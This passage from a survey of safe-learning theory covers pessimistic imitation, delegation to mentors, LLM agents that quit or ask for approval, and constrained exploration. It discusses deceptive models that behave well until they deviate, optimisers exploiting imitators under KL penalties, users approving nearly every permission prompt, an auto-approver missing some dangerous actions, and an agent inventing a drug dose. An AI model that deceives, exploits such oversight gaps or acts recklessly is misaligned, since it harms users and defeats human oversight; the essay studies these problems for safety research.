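| Approve the refund | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Refuse it | 30% | 35% | 20% | 20% |
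| Delete the customer's account | 0% | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| Ask the manager | | | | 30% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the hypotheses, so it deletes the account 4.5% of the time. If hypothesis 1 is true, the manager would never do that. The pessimistic imitator never deletes the account, because one plausible hypothesis rules it out.

Only the manager's own choices count as evidence. If the manager answers ten questions with seven approvals and three refusals, the weights become 78%, 21% and 0.4%. Hypothesis 3 is no longer plausible, and the probability of asking falls from 30% to 10%.

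Realizability matters because the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives an action. If the true hypothesis is on the plausible list, this minimum cannot exceed the true probability, so the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the mentor would. If the true hypothesis is missing, this guarantee can fail. Suppose the real manager never refuses a refund to someone in hospital, but all three hypotheses overlook this. The imitator will then refuse a fifth of such requests without asking.

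Even a true hypothesis can drop off the list after a run of misleading evidence. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. In the refund example, this lower bound is 92% if hypothesis 1 is true. Lowering α makes the imitator safer, but it also asks more often.

### How much the imitator asks

The main theorem limits the asking. If the mentor has A possible actions and θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then

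expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ A × (24/w + 12)/α³

The imitator can ask infinitely many questions even if the sum of its cubed asking probabilities is finite. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would keep asking forever, though less and less often.

The bound is finite but enormous. With three actions, and with w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001 so that the truth stays on the list with 99% probability, the bound is 7 × 10¹⁹. An imitator that made one decision per second could ask every time for two trillion years without exceeding it. Cohen and colleagues call the bound's dependence on α and w disappointing and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

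In the paper's simulation, the imitator asked far fewer questions than the theorem's bound, which is above 10⁴⁴ for this example. The mentor works at a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, deciding each time whether the restaurant should have, for example, a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. The imitator starts with about half a million hypotheses, each covering the tastes of all three clients, and clients quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching those tastes. There were 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with requests on about 12,300 steps per run. The imitator asked the mentor an average of 487 times per run, or for 4% of requests, and no client quit.

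So the bound is a poor guide to how many questions to expect. But the simulation is a favourable case, because the list of hypotheses includes the true mentor by construction and the hypotheses are simple enough for a computer to check every one.

Another theorem limits how much more likely a bad event becomes when the imitator replaces the mentor. Cohen and colleagues argue that this limit should depend on how rare the event was to begin with. Because people arrange their affairs to make devastating events very unlikely, an increase from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than an increase from 1% to 2%. This is a sensible way to think about harms with no obvious maximum.

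The limit is extremely loose. With the numbers above and only 1,000 steps, it is informative only if the mentor's probability of causing the event is below one in 10 to the power of 180 million. For practical purposes, the guarantee covers only what the mentor would never do. It also assumes that the world responds the same way to the mentor and the imitator, which is false if customers treat a machine differently from a manager.

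### Does this solve inner alignment?

Inner alignment is the problem of a trained system acquiring goals of its own. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski observed that most work on the problem had been informal or semi-formal and that this had led to misconceptions. In the most worrying case, a model behaves well throughout training because it is waiting for a better moment to pursue some other goal.

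In February 2021, Cohen presented the imitator on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, in a post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Some hypotheses about the mentor might be deceptive models that predict the mentor perfectly until they deviate. If the true hypothesis is still among the imitator's hypotheses when a deceptive model deviates, the two disagree and the imitator asks the mentor. Cohen wrote that eliminating deceptive models in practice might not be easy.

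Cohen's post (michaelcohen, 2021) drew 123 comments. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away" by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian updating stood for the training process, which could still select a deceptive model. Shah doubted that the paper dealt with what makes the problem hard in practice, but thought it was "clearly doing something solution-like". Hubinger withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the work.

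Hubinger later raised a stronger objection. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small adjustments, produces one network instead of keeping a set of competing hypotheses. That network is usually the easiest one to find that behaves well in training. If it is deceptive, there is no honest alternative to compare it with. Paul Christiano similarly expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, since running many would multiply the computation needed.

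Vanessa Kosoy called Hubinger's first objection "completely unfair". Kosoy argued that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, so solving it there is progress, and that the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning is a separate problem. Hubinger answered that most of the existential risk comes from the latter. Kosoy also suggested ways to apply the method to neural networks, such as training a population of them from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger thought that networks from the same training process would make highly correlated errors, and that this would get worse as networks grew. When Vlad Mikulik raised a similar worry, Cohen agreed that it applied to neural networks and wrote, "I only claim to solve the inner alignment problem in theory".

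Cohen did not accept that a single network would always be the right picture. He argued that a generally intelligent predictor should consider several explanations, since understanding an ambiguous remark already requires this. Hubinger replied that gradient descent could find a network that considers many hypotheses, even if gradient descent does not compare many networks, just as evolution produced intelligent predictors without being one. Hubinger's reply seems right, and it matters because the theorem's protection comes from the comparison made during training.

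Kosoy and Hubinger also discussed training a network on artificial environments to make predictions only when it is confident. If the real world were effectively another sample from the same source, a deceptive network could not tell when training had ended. Hubinger expected any competitive system to be able to tell, for example by reading the internet. They eventually agreed that the difficulty with this proposal is realizability, which Hubinger doubted would hold in practice.

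Christiano raised a problem that even a perfect Bayesian would face. If there are many deceptive hypotheses, each can deviate at a different time and force its own question. The number of questions then depends on the ratio of the deceptive hypotheses' weight to the true one's. For models a trillion bits long, Christiano would not be surprised if the honest one took 100 bits more to specify than a deceptive one, which would make the ratio about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter, because a deceptive model has to compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Nobody can measure this ratio for a real system.

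α is also hard to choose. Koen Holtman considered ten billion equally likely hypotheses with α = 0.0001. Only 10,000 of them make the plausible list, so the true hypothesis is almost certainly missing, and if those 10,000 deviate together, the imitator deviates with them. With α below one in ten billion, all of them stay on the list and the problem disappears. But designers have to know roughly how much weight the true hypothesis has, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can offer no general guidance on this.

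Calling the result a "formal solution" is therefore accurate only if its conditions are stated too. Cohen and Kosoy were right that it is an advance in the ideal case, where it was not obvious that any learner could be safe from deceptive hypotheses, but Hubinger was also right that it does not transfer to a network trained by gradient descent. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) have since responded to six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, including the one from deceptive alignment.

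### The imitator as a base policy

Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed that an optimizer under a KL penalty can stay close to an imitator while behaving in ways the imitated mentor never would. They proposed replacing the usual imitator with the pessimistic one, which never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, as long as the true hypothesis stays on the list. Lowering the base policy's probabilities raises the KL divergence, so a policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the mentor.

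In the refund example, a policy that always deletes the account diverges from the ordinary Bayesian imitator by only 3.1 nats, so a budget of 10 nats allows it. Its divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite, as is its divergence from a manager who never deletes accounts.

Under the stricter limit, ordinary behaviour also counts as a larger departure from the imitator. The pessimistic imitator's three actions have a total probability of only 70%, so any policy that always acts is at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, away from it. A hundred such decisions would add up to 36 nats, even if every one were sensible. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act and, ideally, ask a person instead. They accept that this would limit superhuman performance, and aim for a system that is "decently" superhuman and not catastrophic.

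The researchers tested the ordinary imitator's failure on a real language model, but they could not test the remedy because the exact method is intractable. As of October 2024, they knew of no practical approximation and no state-of-the-art language model trained this way, and they called for a major industry effort to build one.

The obvious substitute for the list of hypotheses is an ensemble, meaning several separately trained networks. Cohen and colleagues thought this might be a step in the right direction, but were reluctant to recommend it where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant kind of hypothesis. If five networks all resembled hypotheses 2 and 3 in the refund example, they would agree that the manager sometimes deletes accounts. The minimum would then be at least 5%, and an optimizer could amplify it. Adding more networks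 of the same kind would not help. Hubinger had raised much the same concern in 2021.

Roboticists were already using cruder versions of the idea. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which a learner became more robust by handing control to its mentor when an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough. Deferring to a mentor when an ensemble disagrees therefore belongs in grade 2 (independent discovery). The minimum rule was still at grade 5 (no trace in practice) in late 2024. To move up, it would need an approximation that reliably includes the one hypothesis that disagrees.

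## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

A learner has to open one of two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever, whatever the learner does. The learner can't know which is which before it chooses. If it opens the left door with probability p, its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is about 10,000 × (1 − p) when the left door is the good one and 10,000 × p when the right door is. At least one of these figures is 5,000 or more, so no policy has low regret in both cases. Unlike a news site testing headlines, this learner can get information only by making a choice it cannot undo.

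The bad room is a trap, meaning a mistake that cannot be undone. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction to the field, describes traps as a big open question because learning theory has no good model of what an agent should do when its environment might contain them. Most theorems about reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming either that the agent can recover from anything or that the environment resets at intervals. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed for such settings eventually fall into every trap they encounter if they explore at random.

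Kosoy instead lets the agent hand a decision to a mentor. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action in every state. Like the Bayesian agents that defer to a mentor, this agent keeps a weighted set of hypotheses, here about both the environment and the mentor. It regularly draws one hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, if any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action, the agent lets the mentor act instead.

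In the two-door example, the agent starts with two hypotheses, one in which the mentor never opens the right door and one in which the mentor never opens the left. Both doors fail the check, so the agent delegates to the mentor. The mentor opens the left door, which eliminates the second hypothesis, so the agent needs no more help.

Kosoy proves that, over a horizon of T rounds, regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) and the number of delegations no faster than T^(1/4). For a million rounds, these rates give a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations. The agent can outperform the mentor, whom it needs mainly to show which actions are safe. Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, so with ten hypotheses the bound on regret over a million rounds is about a million, which is the most reward the agent could lose. The theorem also assumes a finite number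 of states and realizability.

### Why a small average error is not enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers only survival, not reward. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is therefore the product of its payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus its own.

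An agent that survives each round with probability 0.999 has an average error of 0.001, which would be excellent for a bandit algorithm. But its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. To survive 10,000 rounds with 99% probability, it needs an average error of one in a million, and to survive a million rounds with the same probability, it needs one in a hundred million.

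Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as T grows. This is possible even though risk can only accumulate during a run, because the requirement compares runs of different lengths, and the agent can be more careful in every round of a long run than in a short one.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. All it has to learn from is the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. Let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x, and let μ(x, a) be the chance of surviving action a in that situation. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

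|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a fixed number. In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now.

For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually need the same response. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, treating the second spot as the mentor treated the first adds at most 0.01 to the risk. If the danger jumped at 3 mm, size in millimetres would be the wrong measure of distance, and a suitable measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent needs to be told the distances, but it doesn't need to know L or how the measure works.

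### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero as T grows, there are cases in which the mentor always survives and the agent almost certainly does not. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in another. The risk of the wrong action is highest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at the edges, which keeps the example consistent with local generalization.

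With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. If the agent asks for help 1,000 times, there are at least 9,000 sections it never asks about. About 900,000 inputs fall in those sections, where the agent can only guess, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. The expected number of catastrophes is 450,000/40,000, or about 11, and the chance of avoiding all of them is around 0.001%.

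The proof uses too many sections for the agent to ask about each one, but fewer sections than rounds. With as many sections as rounds, each mistake carries so little risk that an agent that is always wrong still survives about 78% of the time. A suitable number exists whenever the agent asks in a vanishing share of rounds.

### How the agent decides when to ask

A real mentor's decisions usually follow some pattern, so an answer about one case helps predict the answers to others. The positive theorem formalizes this pattern by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity.

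The VC dimension is one measure of a policy class's complexity. With two actions, it is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. The class of cutoff rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some size" has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff leads to operating on a small spot but not on a larger one. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

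A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution. (A quantilizer caps actions in the same way, with q in place of σ.) If an adversary can choose the exact inputs, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Even cutoff rules on a continuous scale fail this condition, because an adversary can keep picking a size between the largest spot the mentor left alone and the smallest one they operated on.

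Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero when either condition holds along with local generalization. The algorithm combines an ordinary online learner with a test for unfamiliar cases.

For example, a system might decide whether to operate on spots found in X-rays, with a surgeon as its mentor. The system keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In a small random share of cases, it asks the surgeon and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. In other cases, it draws a policy according to the weights. If that policy proposes waiting, the system searches its stored cases for the most similar one in which the surgeon chose to wait. If that case is similar enough, the system waits. Otherwise it asks the surgeon and stores the answer. A similar case in which the surgeon operated doesn't count, because it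 isn't evidence that waiting is safe.

Neither part would be enough alone. The learner makes few mistakes, but any of them could be fatal. The distance test makes every mistake cheap, but it does not limit how many there are, and with a million mistakes even a tiny cost adds up. Together, they keep the total regret below

number of mistakes × L × distance threshold

### When actions have lasting effects

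In the survival model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, so a bad choice never leads the agent into worse situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. The agent earns reward in an environment that never resets and may have infinitely many states. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each faces the results of its own choices. If the agent opens the wrong door, its regret therefore includes the reward it loses in every round it spends in the bad room.

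They prove that essentially the same algorithm works here, with both regret and the number of questions growing more slowly than T. The proof separates the regret from reaching worse states than the mentor from the regret from acting worse in the states the agent reaches. Because the algorithm works for every survival problem that satisfies the assumptions, they can apply it to one in which "catastrophe" means drifting away from the states the mentor would reach. A round's reward is at most 1, so even a complete departure from the mentor's path loses at most T in total reward. If the total chance of departing approaches zero, the expected loss therefore grows more slowly than T.

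These estimates apply the paper's settings to a one-dimensional problem with a simple class of policies and ignore constants. Over a million rounds, the agent asks about 32,000 random questions, makes about 330 mistakes and uses a distance threshold of 0.001. With L = 1, the total added risk is at most about 0.33. Over a trillion rounds, the agent makes about 21,000 mistakes but uses a threshold of 0.000001, so the bound on total added risk falls to about 0.02.

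Real inputs have many more dimensions, and covering a high-dimensional space with familiar cases takes an enormous number of questions. The bound on the number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. Ignoring its other factors, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share of rounds with a question, over a million rounds | Rounds needed before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
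| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Neural networks often represent an input with thousands of numbers. An agent that used such a representation directly would ask for help on nearly every input for as long as anyone could run it.

Compared with Kosoy's result, this one covers infinitely many states and needs no Bayesian updating, but it guarantees only that the agent matches the mentor. Researchers who instead constrain expected cost typically assume a known safe policy or regular resets, and this agent has neither. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is "not ready for practical usage", citing the number of questions it asks and its need to measure distances between states perfectly. Measuring those distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

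### Agents that fail to notice the unfamiliar

Plaut's group had already tested imperfect detectors. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let the agent ask for help from a second agent trained on the test levels.

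Asking for help always improved the results, but the agent asked at the wrong times. When it asked because it was unsure which action to take, it was mostly at the right-hand wall and had already missed the coin. A standard anomaly detector, which measures how unlike the training data an observation is, served as a practical stand-in for the distance test in the theorem. Using it to decide when to ask worked better than the methods based on the agent's uncertainty, but no better than asking at random moments.

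To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the game's image and learned to ask when the coin was in view. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the image. It asked in 6% of steps when the coin was present and 13% when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often were. The researchers concluded that the agent's representation probably did not include the coin. Running right had always been enough to earn the reward, so the agent did not need to represent the coin.

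This is a serious problem for the theorem's assumptions. Local generalization needs a distance measure under which similar inputs call for similar actions. In the agent's own representation, a level with a coin in the middle looks much like a level without one, but the two call for different actions. A distance test on that representation would classify the situation as familiar. The policy that used the image shows that the image contained the necessary information, but that policy had access to the test levels, which a deployed agent would not have.

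CoinRun is one small game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert, and when to take it back, across 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. The results were not much more encouraging than those from CoinRun. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible.

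Language models have a related difficulty. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to estimate the probability that an agent would complete a household task, given in text form. The estimate worked well for deciding when the agent should give up on a task, but poorly for deciding when it should ask for help with a single step. Help made the situation easier, so the agent took over again, soon got back into difficulty and asked again. In one example, this did worse than asking at random. A policy trained to plan for what happens after help is given did roughly as well with about one intervention per task as an agent that got help at all eight steps. The algorithm in the theorem is less likely to fall into this cycle because it remembers the mentor's answers, whereas these agents did not learn from the help they received.

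### Letting language models quit

A simpler approach is to tell a language model that it may stop, and let it decide when. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models using ToolEmu, a set of 144 scenarios in which an agent uses simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Most of the requests are innocent but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

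The researchers compared three prompts. The baseline didn't mention quitting. The second told the agent it could quit whenever it wanted. The third told it that it must quit if, for example, it could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. In the Bitcoin scenario, the baseline agent sent the money to the first address. With the second prompt, the agent noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With the third, it stopped and asked the user which address to use.

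Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. The explicit instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Models differed enormously in how they responded to the explicit instructions:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
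| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01, then 2.22 | 1.05, then 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89, then 1.87 | 1.16, then 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | 0.88, then 1.30 | 1.05, then 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78, then 2.11 | 1.96, then 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27, then 0.39 | 0.63, then 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45, then 0.41 | 0.78, then 0.81 |

The improvement in safety is real but partly built into the scoring. An agent that takes no risky action gets full marks for safety, so quitting almost guarantees a high score. (Almost, because a few scenarios are emergencies. An agent that refuses to send firefighters to a burning house isn't being safe.)

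The average drop in helpfulness is also misleadingly small, because it combines a loss of about 0.10 for the six proprietary models with a gain of about 0.04 for the six open ones, most of which rarely quit. Another reason for doubt is that ToolEmu's standard instructions for scoring helpfulness are largely about whether the agent completed the task safely, as *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) later found. A reckless agent therefore loses points for both safety and helpfulness, and stopping it lowers neither score much. When Plaut removed the references to safety for the new experiments, a clear trade-off between the two appeared.

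### Caution that survives further training

Plaut mainly wanted to know whether training a model to be helpful would undo earlier training to be cautious. Experiments on chatbots had suggested that it would, since even harmless additional training can weaken a model's refusals. Plaut expected the same for agents but could not test it at first, because all 19 open models he ran lacked caution to begin with and tended to act at the first opportunity. For example, when asked to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug, Qwen 2.5 7B made up a dose of 1,500 mg and entered it in the records.

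He therefore trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to be safe, using DPO on pairs of better and worse attempts at half of the ToolEmu tasks. After this training, the Qwen model asked what the new dose should be. He then trained the safe models to be helpful and tested them on the other half of the tasks. The measure of persistence was

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

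On average, 84% of the gain in safety remained after later helpfulness training, but when helpfulness training came first, later safety training removed nearly all of its effect.

If this holds generally, it's good news for developers, who usually keep training a model after it becomes cautious. But Plaut tested one training method on one benchmark, with models far from the state of the art, and does not rule out that the helpfulness training didn't work well. None of the trained models became both very safe and very helpful, even when Plaut trained for both at once. Some models in his training data, such as GPT-5.1, were already both. They could look up the missing information and then complete the task, which is better than guessing or quitting.

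### When deployed agents ask for approval

The experiments kept one element of the theory, an extra action that lets the agent stop or defer. They replaced the distance test with the model's own judgement, so the theory's guarantee no longer applies. No theorem limits how often a language model will fail to recognize that it should quit, and the near-zero quit rates of some models show that such failures can be frequent.

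The extra action, asking for help, is also older than the theorems. Kosoy credits the "ask for help" setting to work by Clouse from 1997. Neither ToolEmu paper cites Kosoy's theorem or Plaut's, although Plaut worked on both papers. The extra action therefore best fits grade 2 (independent discovery), and the distance test and the guarantee remain at grade 5 (no trace in practice).

Commercial agents already have a version of the extra action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. It found that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A language model made these estimates, and they don't show how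 many of the irreversible actions a person approved first, which is the most relevant figure here.

Claude Code also stops on its own initiative, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 35% of these stops it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval before an action. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

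The agent in the theorem asks fewer questions as it learns what the mentor would do, whereas Claude Code asks for approval less often because users turn the requests off. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they are still monitoring the agent to some extent. But interrupting works only if the user notices the mistake before the agent does something irreversible, such as sending an email.

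The theorem also assumes that the mentor decides what to do, but a user facing a permission prompt only has to click "yes". According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, users approve 93% of these prompts. Many of the requests are presumably fine, but someone who approves nearly everything probably isn't examining each one closely.

Anthropic has since added a mode in which software approves actions in the user's place. Resilient Cyber reports that the software misses 17% of dangerous actions and that Anthropic does not recommend it as a substitute for careful review where the stakes are high. The risk also compounds here. If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions and the misses are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 84%.

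## Safe exploration and constrained learning

An agent with a mentor can find out which actions are dangerous without taking them, but most reinforcement learning agents have no mentor and learn what an action does by trying it. Some of these trials do harm, a problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, calls safe exploration. An agent that makes a bad trial in a video game loses points, but a robot helicopter may crash.

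Standard exploration rules, whether random or optimistic, do nothing to prevent this. Amodei and colleagues suspected that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that follows one bad plan consistently may do more damage than one that acts at random. Yet a little prior knowledge often seems to be enough to avoid the danger. For example, a person can learn about tigers safely by reading a book about them.

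Engineers usually hard-coded an override, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. This works if the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described six more general approaches: penalizing risk, learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation, exploring only where mistakes are recoverable, letting a trusted policy judge what is recoverable, and asking a human. Three formal models make parts of this list precise. One sets a minimum for the total reward so far, another sets a safety requirement for every trial, and the third limits the average harm.

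### A budget for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants a bandit algorithm to improve its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any time. They require that, after every round t,

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α) × t × r₀

where r₀ is the average reward of the default action, r₁, r₂ and so on are the average rewards of the actions the learner picked, and α is 0.1 in this case. The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget for experiments.

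Suppose that readers click the default headline 5% of the time. Each showing of it adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 clicks to the budget. Showing a headline that readers click 3% of the time uses up 0.045 − 0.03 = 0.015 clicks, so three showings of the default offset one of the alternative. At first, the site cannot rule out that nobody will click the alternative, so it has to allow for a loss of 0.045 clicks, which takes nine showings of the default to offset.

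The algorithm, Conservative UCB, lets an ordinary optimistic bandit algorithm propose an action. It works out the lowest plausible budget after that action and plays the default if this is negative. With K alternatives and n rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

√(K × n) + K/(α × r₀)

With four alternatives, a million rounds, α = 0.1 and r₀ = 0.5, the first term is 2,000 and the second, which is the regret added by the safety constraint, is only 80. A naive algorithm that builds up its whole budget before it experiments could have a regret of about 40,000. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case.

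Safety reduces performance only slightly here, partly because the constraint applies only to the running total of clicks. After a million showings of the default headline, the allowed shortfall is 5,000 clicks, so the algorithm could show another headline 111,000 times in a row without getting a click. A company might accept that, but a hospital can't make up for a patient's death with earlier recoveries.

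The budget is also harder to manage when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the default policy may not rebuild the budget immediately, because the default's reward over a limited period can differ a lot from its long-run average, depending on the starting state.

The latest online theory gives a stronger guarantee, but for an easier problem. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that mixes a trusted baseline with an ordinary online learner. It starts by following the baseline almost entirely. When the baseline proves clearly worse than some alternative, the algorithm doubles the learner's share. By then the mixture has outperformed the baseline, and this lead helps offset what the learner might lose with its larger share.

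COMPASS-Hedge's regret against the baseline over T rounds grows no faster than (ln T)², whatever the environment does. Leaving out constants, that is about 190 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for an algorithm whose regret grows like √T. Its regret against the best action is also nearly optimal, both for random data and for an adversary that does not react too strongly to the learner. On daily stock data from 2015 to 2024, the algorithm stayed close to a fund that tracks the S&P 500, while two standard algorithms fell well behind.

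However, COMPASS-Hedge receives information about what every action would have earned, just as an investor can look up the prices of stocks they did not buy. It never has to try an action to learn about it, so it avoids the central difficulty of safe exploration. Wu and colleagues had already noted that the requirement to keep up with a baseline barely reduces performance with such complete feedback, but reduces it much more when learners get only the results of their own actions. Hu and colleagues leave more structured bandit problems and reinforcement learning to future work.

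### Starting from settings known to be safe

If a single bad trial can destroy the equipment, every trial has to be safe. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig faced this problem in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) when they tuned the controller of a real quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Bayesian optimization looks for the best settings in few experiments. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions for untested settings, and the uncertainty of those predictions, to choose the next test. The ordinary version may well choose a setting that crashes the drone.

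The SafeOpt-MC algorithm needs at least one setting known to be safe and an upper bound, L, on how fast the safety measure can change as the setting changes. Suppose the safety measure is a drone's smallest distance from an obstacle, which must not fall below zero, and L is 2 metres per unit of the setting. If the distance at setting 1.0 is at least 0.6 metres, every setting from 0.7 to 1.3 must be safe. The algorithm can then test 1.3. If the distance there is at least 0.4 metres, the safe range extends to 1.5.

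Within the safe range, the algorithm considers only settings that might be the best or might extend the range, and it tests the one with the most uncertain outcome. It uses pessimistic estimates to decide which settings are safe, then optimistic estimates of what a test might reveal to decide which of those are worth considering.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no test ever breaks a safety constraint and the algorithm eventually finds nearly the best setting it can safely reach. It will never find a better setting beyond an unsafe gap, because any algorithm would need either an unsafe test or extra information to cross that gap.

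The guarantee covers each trial, which makes it the strictest of the three. It depends on similar settings having similar effects, an assumption much like local generalization in the theory of asking a mentor. The assumption is reasonable for a controller with a few adjustable numbers, which is about the size of problem Bayesian optimization typically handles.

### A limit on average cost

The third model is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action earns a reward and may change the state the agent is in. The constrained version adds a separate cost for harm. If J_r is a policy's expected total reward and J_c its expected total cost, the problem is to

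maximize J_r subject to J_c ≤ d

where the designers choose the limit d. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making this the standard way to state safety requirements.

The usual method of solving it, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier:

J_r − λ × (J_c − d)

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks any λ of at least zero to make this expression as small as possible. If the cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make the expression as negative as they like by increasing λ. If the cost is below the limit, their best choice is λ = 0, which leaves J_r. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the most reward within the limit.

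In training, the two sides take turns. The policy changes a little to increase the expression for the current λ, and then λ changes in the direction that reduces it:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_c − d))

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the policy is too costly and falls when there is room to spare.

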